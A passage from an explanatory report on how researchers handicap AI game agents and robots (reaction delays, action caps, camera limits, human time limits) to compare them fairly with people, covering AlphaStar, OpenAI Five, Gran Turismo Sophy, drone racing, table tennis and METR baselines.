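A handicap can show how far ahead an AI system is without showing why. To find out why, researchers can weaken one suspected advantage, such as fast reactions, and measure how much of the lead is left. Many of the best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2022, when developers trained game-playing agents mainly by *reinforcement learning*. In this method, an agent plays a huge number of games and becomes more likely to repeat whatever helped it win. Those agents usually reacted faster than people. Agents built on large language models are often too slow for a real-time game, so several experiments in 2026 paused the game for them.

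### Aim and reactions in Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, a mode of the first-person video game Quake III Arena, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base, and the team with the most captures after five minutes wins. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepMind agents trained to play on randomly generated maps. In a tournament with 40 experienced players, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people.

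The agents saw a less detailed picture than people did and had coarser controls, which may explain why they rarely tagged anyone from far away. At short range, they were faster and more accurate than people. On average, they tried to tag a new opponent 258 milliseconds after it appeared, while people took 559 milliseconds. The agents' accuracy was 80%, compared with 48% for people.

To find out how much accuracy mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues discarded some of the agents' tags, without retraining the agents, and had them play a team of medium-skill scripted bots. The agents won almost every game at their normal accuracy and 90% at an accuracy of 40%, which is below the human level. With human-like accuracy, they won more often than people did. The researchers concluded that accuracy was only one factor in the agents' success.

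The evidence for this is weaker when measured by the average margin in flags instead of the share of games won. The impaired agents' average margin was about the same as people's, so by that measure, better aim could explain much of the agents' lead.

The bots were also too weak for a sensitive test. When an agent wins nearly every game, it can become much worse before its win rate drops noticeably. A drop in win rate from 99% to 90% is a loss of more than 400 Elo points, while a drop from 50% to 41% is a loss of only about 63.

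The researchers tested reaction time in a similar way, by randomly discarding tagging actions so that agents took longer to tag an opponent. The win rate did not change until the average time reached 448 milliseconds, when it dropped to 85%. But people took 627 milliseconds on average, so these results do not show how the agents would do at human speed. The method also slowed only tagging, so an agent could still see an opponent and turn or run away without delay.

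A follow-up study dealt with most of these problems. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%.

The researchers chose this delay to match the reaction times reported in other studies of video-game players. It also looks reasonable by the first study's measure. If the delay simply added to the original agents' 258 milliseconds, the new agents would try to tag an opponent after about 525 milliseconds, close to the human time of 559 milliseconds. The delayed agents and the people tagged opponents about equally often, but the agents captured, picked up and recovered more flags. This is good evidence that the agents' lead did not depend on superhuman reactions.

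The agents also had a weakness unrelated to speed. They were very good at Capture the Flag in general but could not adapt to opponents who had studied them. In the first study, two professional games testers practised against the agents on a single complex map and were winning consistently after six hours. The testers had mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their own movements to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

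### Learning to play with a delay

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fighting game so fast that it pushes people to the limits of their reaction time. Agents without a delay had already beaten professionals at it. *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) tested how agents performed when their actions were delayed. The researchers put each action an agent chose into a queue, so that it took effect a fixed number of steps later. They trained separate agents for a day each against the game's built-in opponent, with delays from zero to 250 milliseconds. Agents with longer delays learned more slowly and ended with much lower scores. The researchers repeated the experiment on six Atari games with delays of up to 333 milliseconds. Longer delays clearly lowered scores on five of them, and the results on Ms. Pac-Man were mixed.

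A delay makes an agent act late, and in a situation it could not observe when it chose the action. By the time the action takes effect, the agent's character may be in mid-air or stunned by an attack, and the right move will be different. People have the same difficulty and seem to overcome it by prediction. In some optical illusions, people see a moving object slightly ahead of where it is.

Firoiu and colleagues gave their agents a similar ability. Suppose an agent has a delay of four steps. When it chooses an action, the four actions it chose before are still in the queue. A neural network, P, predicts what each of them will do in turn:

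predicted state after step i + 1 = P(predicted state after step i, next action in the queue)

The agent starts from the state it can see and predicts four steps ahead to estimate the state in which its new action will take effect. It then chooses an action to suit that state. In games between agents with a four-step delay, those that predicted all four steps easily outperformed those that predicted two or none.

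The researchers then tested their agents against the professional Professor Pro, who ranked 41st in the world. An agent with a delay of 200 milliseconds and no prediction lost all six games after seven days of training. An agent with the same delay that could predict won three of eight games after only three days of training. A predicting agent with a delay of about 233 milliseconds and more training won two of seven.

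These results make it harder to interpret any test that simply adds a delay. Part of the first agent's weakness came from a design that could not cope with delay, which people have had their whole lives to learn to do. A researcher who saw only that agent might wrongly conclude that an agent with human reaction times has no chance against a professional. Speed probably helped the earlier, undelayed agents beat professionals, since the delayed ones lost more games than they won, but 21 games against one player are too few to show how much.

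Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) observe in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* that game characters often become much weaker when developers remove their superhuman precision. The Melee results suggest that a better design can sometimes recover part of the lost strength.

### What a human-like delay leaves in place

In 2018, agents for another fighting game, Blade & Soul, played five professionals. The researchers gave the agents an average delay of 230 milliseconds to match the professionals' reaction time (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019: *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Both sides also played the same type of character with the same skills. The researchers had trained three agents with different rewards, so that one fought aggressively, one defensively, and one in between.

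The agents won 62% of the games overall, but their playing style made a large difference. The aggressive agent won 11 games and lost one, the balanced agent won five and lost seven, and the defensive agent won five and lost five. All three had the same delay, so reaction time can't explain the gap.

In interviews, the players gave a partial explanation. People often need short breaks between exchanges of blows, and the aggressive agent never let up. The agents' results against an AI opponent, which has no need to rest, support this explanation. In 1,000 games each, the aggressive agent won 59.5%, slightly less than the balanced agent's 63.8% and the defensive agent's 63.2%, so its style seems to have been especially effective against people. The aggressive agent played only 12 games against people, because the two professionals in the preliminary tests could play each agent as often as they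 liked. But the delay equalised only one physical difference between the agents and the players, and the players' need for rest may have decided many of the games.

Delays mattered much less in a racing game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that Sony developed to race against the game's best drivers. Sophy normally responded in 23 to 30 milliseconds, while professional athletes are often said to need 200 to 250. The researchers retrained it with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds and had each version drive alone around the track where Sophy's lead over people was smallest. All three were still faster than the best human.

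Sophy acted ten times a second. In tests at rates from 5 to 60 times a second, rates above ten gave no substantial gain either.

In the delay tests, Sophy had a map of the track and no opponents, so it could prepare for each corner well in advance. It could not have prepared in the same way for an opponent braking unexpectedly. The tests therefore show that Sophy could drive a fast lap without superhuman reactions, but they do not show whether it could overtake without them.

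A human driver's improvement suggests that some of Sophy's speed came from how it took the corners. In July 2021, Valerio Gallo's best lap on this track was 114.466 seconds and Sophy's was 114.249. Gallo had been able to watch a "ghost" of Sophy's car as he drove. He later cut his time to 114.181 seconds, faster than Sophy's July lap. His reactions are unlikely to have changed much, so he had probably learned a better way to take the corners, although extra practice may also have helped.

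### Action rate and sight in StarCraft II

DeepMind's AlphaStar earned a Grandmaster rating in online StarCraft II games while playing under several limits. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that they settled these limits with professional players and the game's publisher because there is no consensus on what makes a real-time match between people and computers fair. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. It saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, but could select its own units anywhere on the map.

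The researchers ran *ablations*, experiments that remove or change one part of the system at a time, to find out what individual parts contributed. They used a single map, one pairing of the game's three races and much less training to limit the computing required.

In one ablation, the researchers trained agents with action caps of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 100% and 200% of AlphaStar's, and one with no cap, and rated them by their games against a set of test agents. The agent with AlphaStar's own cap had the highest Elo rating, 1,540. The agent with a 0% cap could not act, and its rating was set to zero. The other five were rated between 1,145 and 1,536. An agent rated 1,145 would score about 9% against one rated 1,540.

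Tighter caps made the agents worse, as expected, but so did looser caps, even though an agent with a higher cap can do everything an agent with a lower one can. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the extra actions may have affected what the agents learned. With more actions available, an agent can win more games by controlling its units more precisely, so it may spend its training perfecting this control instead of discovering new strategies.

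Elsewhere, the paper describes a difficulty that shows how this could happen. An agent that has learned to control ground units well will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them. Reinforcement learning therefore discourages it from trying them, even if aircraft would eventually be the better choice. The more an agent gains from precise control of its existing army, the more it gives up by trying something else.

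This explanation is plausible, but the ratings alone do not establish it. Researchers could test it by taking the agent trained with the normal cap and evaluating it without one. If it beat the agent trained without a cap, the extra actions must have weakened that agent during training. They could also count how many different strategies each agent used.

If the explanation is right, a cap on actions can remove an irrelevant advantage and also lead an agent to develop more of the strategic skill that the researchers want to measure. An agent trained without limits would then be a poor guide to how well a limited one could plan.

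Another ablation tested the camera restriction. Agents that could see only through the camera won 87% of their games against the strongest built-in opponent used in the tests, while agents without the restriction won 96%. The wider view therefore helped, but these agents had only learned to imitate human games. The finished AlphaStar, which had also gone through reinforcement learning, might have relied on the wider view more or less than they did.

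### Agents that are too slow for the game

In 2026, researchers tested general-purpose AI models on games, which the models played by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. These models may take several seconds to choose an action, and the game continues while they do. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) describes an agent playing Snake that decided to turn left, which was safe when it looked at the screen. By the time the command took effect, the snake had moved down, and the turn killed it.

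Many tests avoid this problem by pausing the game while the model thinks. *GameWorld* (2026), which has both paused and real-time versions, treats the paused score as a measure of decision quality alone. It also warns against comparing the two scores directly, because an agent gets the same number of actions in each version but plays for longer in real time, where the game continues while the agent thinks.

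*OmniGameArena* (2026) instead charged each model's thinking time against the match clock. In a single-player task, every model's score fell. The average score per action hardly changed, so the models were making fewer decisions of about the same quality. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the slowest model and completed the fewest actions, yet it scored the most per action with or without the clock. When models played each other in other games under the same rules, the clock narrowed the gaps between them without changing their order, and it even helped in a survival game where the best policy was to stay nearly still.

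*LiveCraft* (2026) varied sight and control as well as time. The researchers could pause an open-world game while a model computed its next action, describe the scene in text instead of showing the screen, and replace the keyboard and mouse with simpler commands.

For agents that used the screen, average deaths per run fell from between 2.9 and 27 to between 0.6 and 1.1 when the game was paused, mostly because the paused runs covered much less game time. Deaths per hour of game time fell from 8.2 to 3.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but only from 7.4 to 6.9 for GPT-6-astra, and one model did not improve at all. None of the agents that used the screen completed any of the game's eight stages, even with the game paused.

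Pausing helped much more when the agents had the simpler commands. With these commands and pausing, each model completed two to five stages, compared with at most two in real time. When the agents had only the screen, keyboard and mouse, their trouble with seeing and controlling the game hid the effect of slow thinking. A researcher who had tested pausing only under those conditions might have decided that slow thinking was not much of a problem. Bitterman warned about this kind of interaction between variables.

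If researchers compare people with a model that plays a paused game, they should pause the game for the people too, or the model will have an advantage.

### How the designs differ

The experiments on reinforcement-learning agents used quite different designs, even when they limited the same thing.

| Game | What the researchers limited | When the limit applied | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag, 2018 | Accuracy and time to tag | Test only | A range of values for each |
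| Capture the Flag, 2019 | Delay before seeing the game | Training and test | 267 ms |
| Super Smash Bros. Melee | Delay before acting | Training and test | 0 to 250 ms |
| Blade & Soul | Delay before acting | Matches with professionals | 230 ms on average |
| Gran Turismo | Delay before seeing the track | Training and test | 100, 200 and 250 ms |
| StarCraft II | Number of actions | Training and test | Seven caps, including none |
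| StarCraft II | View of the map | Training and test | With and without a camera |

A limit applied only during the test is easy to vary because the same agent can play under every setting, but the agent, like an athlete in a simulation study, has had no time to adapt. Training the agent under the limit gives it time to adapt, though the result still depends on the agent's design, as it did for the Melee agents, and on the length of training. Agents with long delays learned Melee more slowly, and after one day of training it was unclear how much of the gap would have closed with more time.

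AlphaStar's agents trained with a camera view and a cap on actions. Only in real-time matches did they also have a delay of about 110 milliseconds, the time needed to process the game and send commands. Each time an agent looked at the game, it chose when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to notice a surprise attack.

Limits on the rate of actions also differ in the period they cover. An agent allowed to average 264 actions per minute over a ten-minute game could take 100 per minute for eight minutes, then 920 per minute during a two-minute battle. AlphaStar was limited to 22 actions every five seconds, which is also 264 per minute, so it could not save up actions for a battle. It could still have used all 22 within one second. A cap meant to prevent superhuman bursts has to cover a period about as short as the bursts.

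Averages can mislead for delays too. A person who takes 250 milliseconds on average will sometimes take much longer, such as when her attention wanders. An agent with a fixed delay never has such lapses, and it can learn to predict exactly that far ahead. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a more realistic approach for AI partners that share control of a task. Each agent had a delay for thinking, another for moving, and a recovery period before its next action. Each delay varied from moment to moment, following a distribution with a long tail of slow responses that psychologists use to model human reaction times. The agents also could not notice small changes in speed or direction.

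Combining limits this way makes an agent more like a person overall, but if its performance drops, researchers cannot tell which limit was responsible without also testing them separately. Limiting one thing at a time can leave the agent with other advantages. The Melee agents had human-like delays, but they could still act up to 1,800 times a minute, while top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400. If such an agent had won, its rate of actions might have helped.

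### What a dose-response curve adds

The Blade & Soul matches used only one delay setting, an average of 230 milliseconds, so they do not show how results change with delay. The balanced agent lost seven of its 12 games, but it might have won most of them at 200 milliseconds, and the aggressive agent might have started losing at 260.

In solo laps, Sophy was faster than the best human at all three delays tested, from 100 to 250 milliseconds, so it hardly matters there which delay is closest to human reaction time. In Melee, the AI's performance depended heavily on the delay, so a small disagreement about human reaction time could change the conclusion.

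A curve can also reveal a pattern that a comparison of two settings would not. If the AlphaStar researchers had compared their chosen cap only with a tighter one, it would have seemed that more actions always helped.

The skill that a game tests may change as a constraint tightens. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a simplified fighting game for AI research, has an adjustable delay between choosing an action and carrying it out. With no delay, agents can respond to every attack after it starts, so the game tests only reaction. As the delay grows, they have to predict more of their opponent's moves, so their win rate measures a different skill. At very long delays, they play almost at random. Moderate delays are therefore better for comparing how well agents anticipate an opponent, because the agents cannot simply react but can still make useful predictions.

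## Matches between AI systems and human champions

The experiments in the previous section changed one limit and compared the results. A public match between an AI system and a champion usually happens once, under one set of limits, and the two sides differ in many ways. Like a doctor's case report on a single patient, it can establish that something is possible but not how often it happens or what caused it.

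In 2011, IBM's computer Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Contestants cannot buzz in until the host has finished reading the clue. Watson received an electronic signal at that moment and could press its buzzer faster and more consistently than a person. A champion who knew the answer just as well could still lose the race to the buzzer, so the final scores reflect a mix of Watson's knowledge and its speed.

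### AlphaStar's ten wins

In December 2018, DeepMind arranged two private series of StarCraft II games between AlphaStar and professional players. Dario "TLO" Wünsch lost 5–0 on 12 December, and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz lost 5–0 a week later. AlphaStar had learned to play only one of the game's three races, the Protoss, and only against Protoss opponents, so both players had to play Protoss. MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, but TLO normally played Zerg.

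AlphaStar's agents saw every visible unit on the map at once and received its health and position as data. They reacted after 350 milliseconds on average. In an online discussion, the AlphaStar researcher Oriol Vinyals said that DeepMind had capped the agents at 600 actions per minute over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a full minute. An agent could therefore take 50 actions in a five-second fight, as long as it slowed down afterwards.

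DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019. *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that the system had averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and concluded that it had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or its view of the map. Five days later, DeepMind added that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that the system's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

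The scores alone leave much uncertain about how the agents compare with the players. An agent that beats MaNa in only 55% of games has a 5% chance of winning five in a row. The players also faced a different agent in every game, so finding a weakness in one game might not help them in the next.

### What the average left out

Rick Korzekwa, of the research group AI Impacts, used recordings of the games to see what each side was doing when it acted fastest. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that in AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa averaged 270. MaNa also had the higher five-second peak, at 615 APM to AlphaStar's 495.

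MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak while picking targets, moving units and using their special abilities in the battle that probably decided the game.

Korzekwa then examined 15 games between human professionals. They often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but their peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350. He could not say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 with useful combat orders alone. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times in its five wins against MaNa, and its fastest burst in each game was close to 500 or higher.

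A comparison of averages did not show this advantage because an average counts a repeated key press in a quiet minute the same as a precise order in battle. Korzekwa, who calls himself a poor player, raised his rate from 50 to 130 APM with pointless clicks and did about as well as before. AlphaStar wasted few actions, so it could have a lower average than MaNa and still give more useful orders in the seconds that mattered most. The cap of 600 APM over five seconds did not prevent this, because people reach that rate only when most of their actions are easy or redundant.

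Korzekwa's method has weaknesses. He judged by eye whether players were fighting, and his software sometimes recorded actions a few seconds early or late. On the other hand, he looked for games with unusually fast players, which should have made people look faster than the typical professional.

Counts of AlphaStar's actions also disagree. *Did AlphaStar just click faster?*, a summary of a critique by Aleksi Pietikäinen, reports five-second bursts above 1,000 actions per minute (APM), well over the stated cap. Part of the discrepancy may come from the game's own counter, which can register one of the agent's actions as up to three, according to a later DeepMind announcement also titled *AlphaStar* (2019).

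This is good evidence that AlphaStar was faster in battle, but weaker evidence that speed decided the games. Korzekwa thought speed probably did decide them, though he accepted that good strategy can make up for slower play, and nobody knew by how much. The lowest peak speed in combat that he found for a winning professional was 215 actions per minute. A rematch with AlphaStar capped at that rate would have tested the question more directly.

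### The loss with a camera

On the day of the announcement, MaNa won a live game against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera to see different parts of the map, as people do. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar lost as soon as it played without one of its superhuman advantages.

Korzekwa considered three explanations. One is that the agent could not cope with the camera. Compared with the agents that had beaten MaNa, it seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map and less likely to split its army. But DeepMind had also trained two new agents, one with the camera and one without, and their ratings in games against other AI agents were almost equal. So the camera may have been only a small handicap against AI opponents, though they might not have tested the agent's attention as MaNa did.

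Another possible explanation is that the agent had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. The agents that played TLO had also trained for about half as long, and they lost 94% of their training games against those that later beat MaNa.

Finally, all the agents may have had weaknesses that a skilled player could exploit, and MaNa may have found one in his sixth game. He won with a harassment tactic that AlphaStar repeatedly failed to handle. Players who faced later versions saw other elementary mistakes, such as an agent trapping itself in its base with its own buildings.

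Korzekwa thought the first two explanations were the main ones. The match result is not enough to tell the explanations apart, and one loss is weak evidence that anything had changed, since an agent that wins 80% of its games still loses one in five. DeepMind could have tested the explanations separately by having MaNa play several games against a whole-map agent with seven days of training and a camera agent with 14 days.

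### AlphaStar on the public ladder

In July 2019, DeepMind began entering AlphaStar anonymously in ordinary online games on the European ladder, where players rise through the ranks by winning. AlphaStar now had the camera view and the cap of 22 actions in five seconds described earlier, and each camera movement counted as an action. In the recordings Korzekwa checked, AlphaStar never exceeded 380 APM, and its highest peak did not occur in combat.

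The final version of AlphaStar played 30 games with each race. Vinyals and colleagues report ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, all high enough for Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in a region. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players.

Ninety games against opponents chosen by the ladder's matchmaking system are much better evidence of general strength than ten games against two people. They also allow a rough comparison with TLO, whose own rating was 6,336. The researchers modelled a player's chance of winning as

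chance of winning = Φ(rating gap / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap into a probability between zero and one. By this formula, TLO would win 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent. He had lost 5–0 to the earlier version. The tighter limits may account for some of the change, but the training was also different, and in December TLO had been playing an unfamiliar race.

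Some differences in the interface remained. The agent received information that people have to infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of an enemy unit. It could aim more accurately than people at places outside the camera's view, but less accurately within it. TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits, said that the agent's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman. He knew the game far better than most other possible judges, but he was also a co-author of the paper.

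The ladder also kept players from studying AlphaStar's habits, because they did not know they were playing against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against someone who played it repeatedly. According to Canaan and colleagues, Kasparov had made a related complaint about Deep Blue, arguing that IBM should have let him see the computer's earlier games, while IBM's team had prepared openings specifically for him. None of those openings came up in the match.

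Korzekwa concluded from the AlphaStar matches that either AI could plan ahead, balance priorities and develop tactics that work, or StarCraft required less of these skills than it seemed to. The ladder result makes speed a less likely explanation for AlphaStar's strength, but it does not settle which of the two is right. A version trained only to imitate human games ranked above 84% of players, so some of what looked like planning may have come from copying people's plans.

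### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, used a separate copy of the same neural network for each of its five heroes. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system received about 16,000 values describing the game each time it acted. People could find almost all the same information, but they had to click on units and open menus. The researchers accepted this difference because they wanted to study planning, not vision. Training on images would also have required many times more computing power.

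OpenAI Five played the game at 30 frames per second. It observed every fourth frame, and each action took effect four frames after the observation it was based on. A surprising event could happen one to four frames before the next observation, so the response came five to eight frames after the event, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. People take about 250 milliseconds to react in simple laboratory tests, and probably longer in a real game.

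OpenAI Five's average reaction time was also similar to a human's, but it did not depend on what else was happening in the game, whereas people react more slowly when they are busy. Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who noticed that the system interrupted spells and combined its heroes' abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people. A journalist compared it to a team with programmable mice and telepathy. The five networks received nearly the same information and pooled part of it before acting, so, unlike human teammates, they did not have to talk to one another to coordinate.

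OpenAI removed some restrictions on the game as the system improved. In early matches, each team had several couriers (units that carry items to the heroes) instead of the usual one.

| Date | Opponents | Main conditions | OpenAI Five's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI's own team and an audience team | Same heroes on both sides, several couriers, no invisibility | 4–0 |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators | Several couriers; audience chose heroes in one game | 2–1 |
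| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Several couriers | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Two professional-level teams | Heroes set in advance | 0–2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | Heroes set in advance in two games | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | Same heroes on both sides in two games | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | Teams chose heroes | 3–0 |
| April 2019 | OG | Teams chose heroes | 2–0 |

The return to one courier may not explain the two losses in late August. OpenAI Five had already lost two of three games to Team Secret in games with several couriers, and its later opponents could not beat it in games with one, though by then it had trained for months longer. The restrictions, the opponents and the amount of training all changed together, so the results do not show how much any restriction mattered.

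When OpenAI Five played OG, both teams were still limited to 17 of the game's 117 heroes. This limit affected them unequally, because the human players could not use much of what they knew about the other 100, while OpenAI Five had never learned to play them.

The small pool also helped OpenAI Five choose its team. There are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five from 17 heroes, and OpenAI calculated the system's chance of winning with each one in advance. With 117 heroes, there would be over 22 quadrillion. In the first game against OG, the system's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first choice. That estimate might have been wrong, but it suggests that part of the system's advantage came from choosing heroes before play began.

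After the match, OpenAI let the public play against the system for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% if we exclude the 3,140 games that people abandoned, which OpenAI counted as wins. Only 29 of 3,193 teams won a game, but according to Canaan and colleagues, one of them won ten in a row. A high win rate can therefore hide a weakness that a few people know how to exploit. Berner and colleagues held the public event partly to look for such weaknesses, because they recognised that a single win over the world champions could not rule them out.

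### Drone racing

In a physical contest, sensing and moving are part of the task, but organisers still have to decide which sensors and bodies to allow. This choice is relatively easy in drone racing, because human pilots already steer by video from a camera on the drone. Swift, the University of Zurich's system, also used an onboard camera, along with motion sensors. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions in 2022, and the results were published in 2023.

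In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at an international competition in Abu Dhabi, a win that ESA (2025) describes as a first. The drone had one camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. DroneXL (2026) reports that the drone did all its computing on board, with no external tracking, and that its neural network sent commands directly to the electronics that drive the motors. It reached 95.8 km/h and beat three former league champions in the final, according to heise online's *Autonomous drone beats human drone world champion in race*.

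These rules mean that position data from cameras around the hall cannot explain the win. The drone had to work out its position from its own view, which is one of the hardest parts of autonomous racing. However, Czech Technical University's *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)* notes that the teams had maps of the track and training data in advance. The race therefore tested how fast the drones could fly a course their developers had prepared for, not how well they could learn a new one.

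At the next championship, in January 2026, however, the human world champion, Minchan Kim, narrowly beat an AI drone in the final race, according to tbreak's *Man vs Machine*. TII Racing's autonomous drone set the fastest lap of the championship, 12.032 seconds, in another part of the event.

This does not necessarily mean that AI drones had become worse. The pilots and the machines may have differed from the year before, and chance can decide a close race. Setting a fast lap in a speed test is also different from beating an opponent, as the Gran Turismo experiments with solo driving showed. To find out which side was better at racing in 2026, the organisers would have needed to hold a series of races between the same drones and pilots.

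### Table tennis

Earlier table tennis robots mostly played beginners or amateurs, often with modified equipment that limited the ball's speed and spin, according to Nature Asia. Sony AI's robot, Ace, plays under official competition rules with an eight-jointed arm. In April 2025, it won three of five matches against elite players, who had over ten years' experience and had competed in regional or national championships. It lost both matches against professionals. Ace won seven of 13 games against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals, according to *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* (SlashGear).

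A year later, Ace was beating professionals regularly. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports results from February to April 2026 against eight players with current or past world rankings. Ace won at least one match against seven of them. It won every match against Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's rankings, and Miu Hirano, who had once been fifth. Four of the eight, not including Kihara and Hirano, played in internal tests without external umpires.

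The table tennis robot Ace tracks the ball with nine cameras around the court. Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) adds that three more camera systems measure spin. Ace takes about 20 milliseconds to react to what it sees, while elite players take roughly 230, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*. In the roughly 210 milliseconds between the two, a ball travelling at 15 metres per second covers more than three metres, which is longer than the table.

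Fast reactions are a legitimate part of table tennis, so they don't invalidate a claim that Ace can beat professionals at the sport. They matter more if the claim is that Ace reads the game like a professional. A person who takes 230 milliseconds to react has to anticipate many shots from her opponent's movements and habits, while Ace can wait until it has seen much more of the ball's flight. Sony AI trained the newer version to move into position early, but that version's wins don't show how much it relies on this. Matches with an added delay of, say, 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds would help to measure that reliance.

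Power is a less likely explanation. In the 2026 matches, Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals did but could not produce their heaviest spin. Ace's improvement since 2025 is harder to explain, because Sony AI changed several things at once. The team gave Ace a larger neural network and trained it on shots from matches with professionals. They also fitted stronger motors, removed over 4 kg from the robot and cut the time it took to detect the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds.

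The professionals were also playing Ace for the first time. Hirano said she normally looks for signs that an opponent is discouraged or flustered, but the robot showed none. She also found its shots hard to predict because it moved into place and stopped before hitting the ball. Practice might reduce some of these difficulties, as it did for the games testers who learned to beat the Capture the Flag agents. Only one professional, Shiomi, returned for a second session. Ace won 75% of their matches in the first session and all of them in the second, but the sessions were three weeks apart, and one player is too few to show whether people can adapt.

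### Humanoid running races

On 19 April 2026, a humanoid robot called Lightning ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record, which the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo had set in Lisbon the month before, was 57 minutes and 20 seconds, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). The winner of the first robot race, in 2025, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to Fortune (2026). Only six of the 21 entrants finished that race, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A humanoid robot just beat the human world record* (2026).

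Lightning, built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, steered itself using several kinds of sensor. PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon, defeating the human world record* reports that its legs were about 95 cm long, a length Honor modelled on outstanding human athletes, and that a liquid-cooling system kept it from overheating. Human runners have to manage their own heat and limited energy, and can improve both through training, while Lightning relied on its engineers to solve these problems.

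The robot's time is therefore good evidence that a machine with two legs and roughly human proportions can keep its balance at high speed for 21 kilometres. It is little evidence of endurance in the sense that makes Kiplimo's record impressive. Cars have been faster than runners for over a century, so the result was interesting because the robot had to run. Allowing wheels would have removed the difficulty, much as allowing a robot as big as the goal would in football.

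The organisers handicapped remote-controlled robots to reward those that navigated on their own. About 40% of the entrants did so, according to Daily Sabah's *Humanoid robot outpaces humans in half-marathon Beijing race*, while people steered the rest by remote control. A remote-controlled Lightning finished first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. But Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* explains that the rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. This raised that robot's time to almost 58 minutes, so the autonomous robot won.

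Any such factor is partly arbitrary, but the autonomous robot would still have won with any factor above about 1.04.

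## Human baselines and the limits placed on the people tested

In most comparisons between people and AI, the human baseline comes from the scores of recruited participants. Unlike a champion in a public match, they may not know the task well or have a strong reason to do well. Researchers choose whom to recruit, how to pay them, how long they can work, and what they can look up. Each of these choices is a constraint, even if nobody thought of it as one, and can change the conclusion as much as a delay imposed on the AI.

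### Time limits

In 2024 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes RE-Bench as a set of machine-learning research engineering tasks. When each side had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours each, the experts were narrowly ahead. With a total of 32 hours each, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

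The experts gained more from extra time than the agents did, probably because a person has to read unfamiliar code before improving it, while an agent can start changing it within seconds. If METR had tested only the two-hour limit, the agents would have looked far better than the experts. Two hours is a sensible limit for claims about small jobs, but not about research projects that last for weeks. Those agents and the point at which the experts overtook them are long out of date, but an evaluation with a single time limit still measures performance only at that limit.

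METR's later work uses human time as a scale. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, and a task's length is the time that people need for it. A horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the model works for 12 hours. It means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. METR assumes that success falls with length along this curve:

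chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^β)

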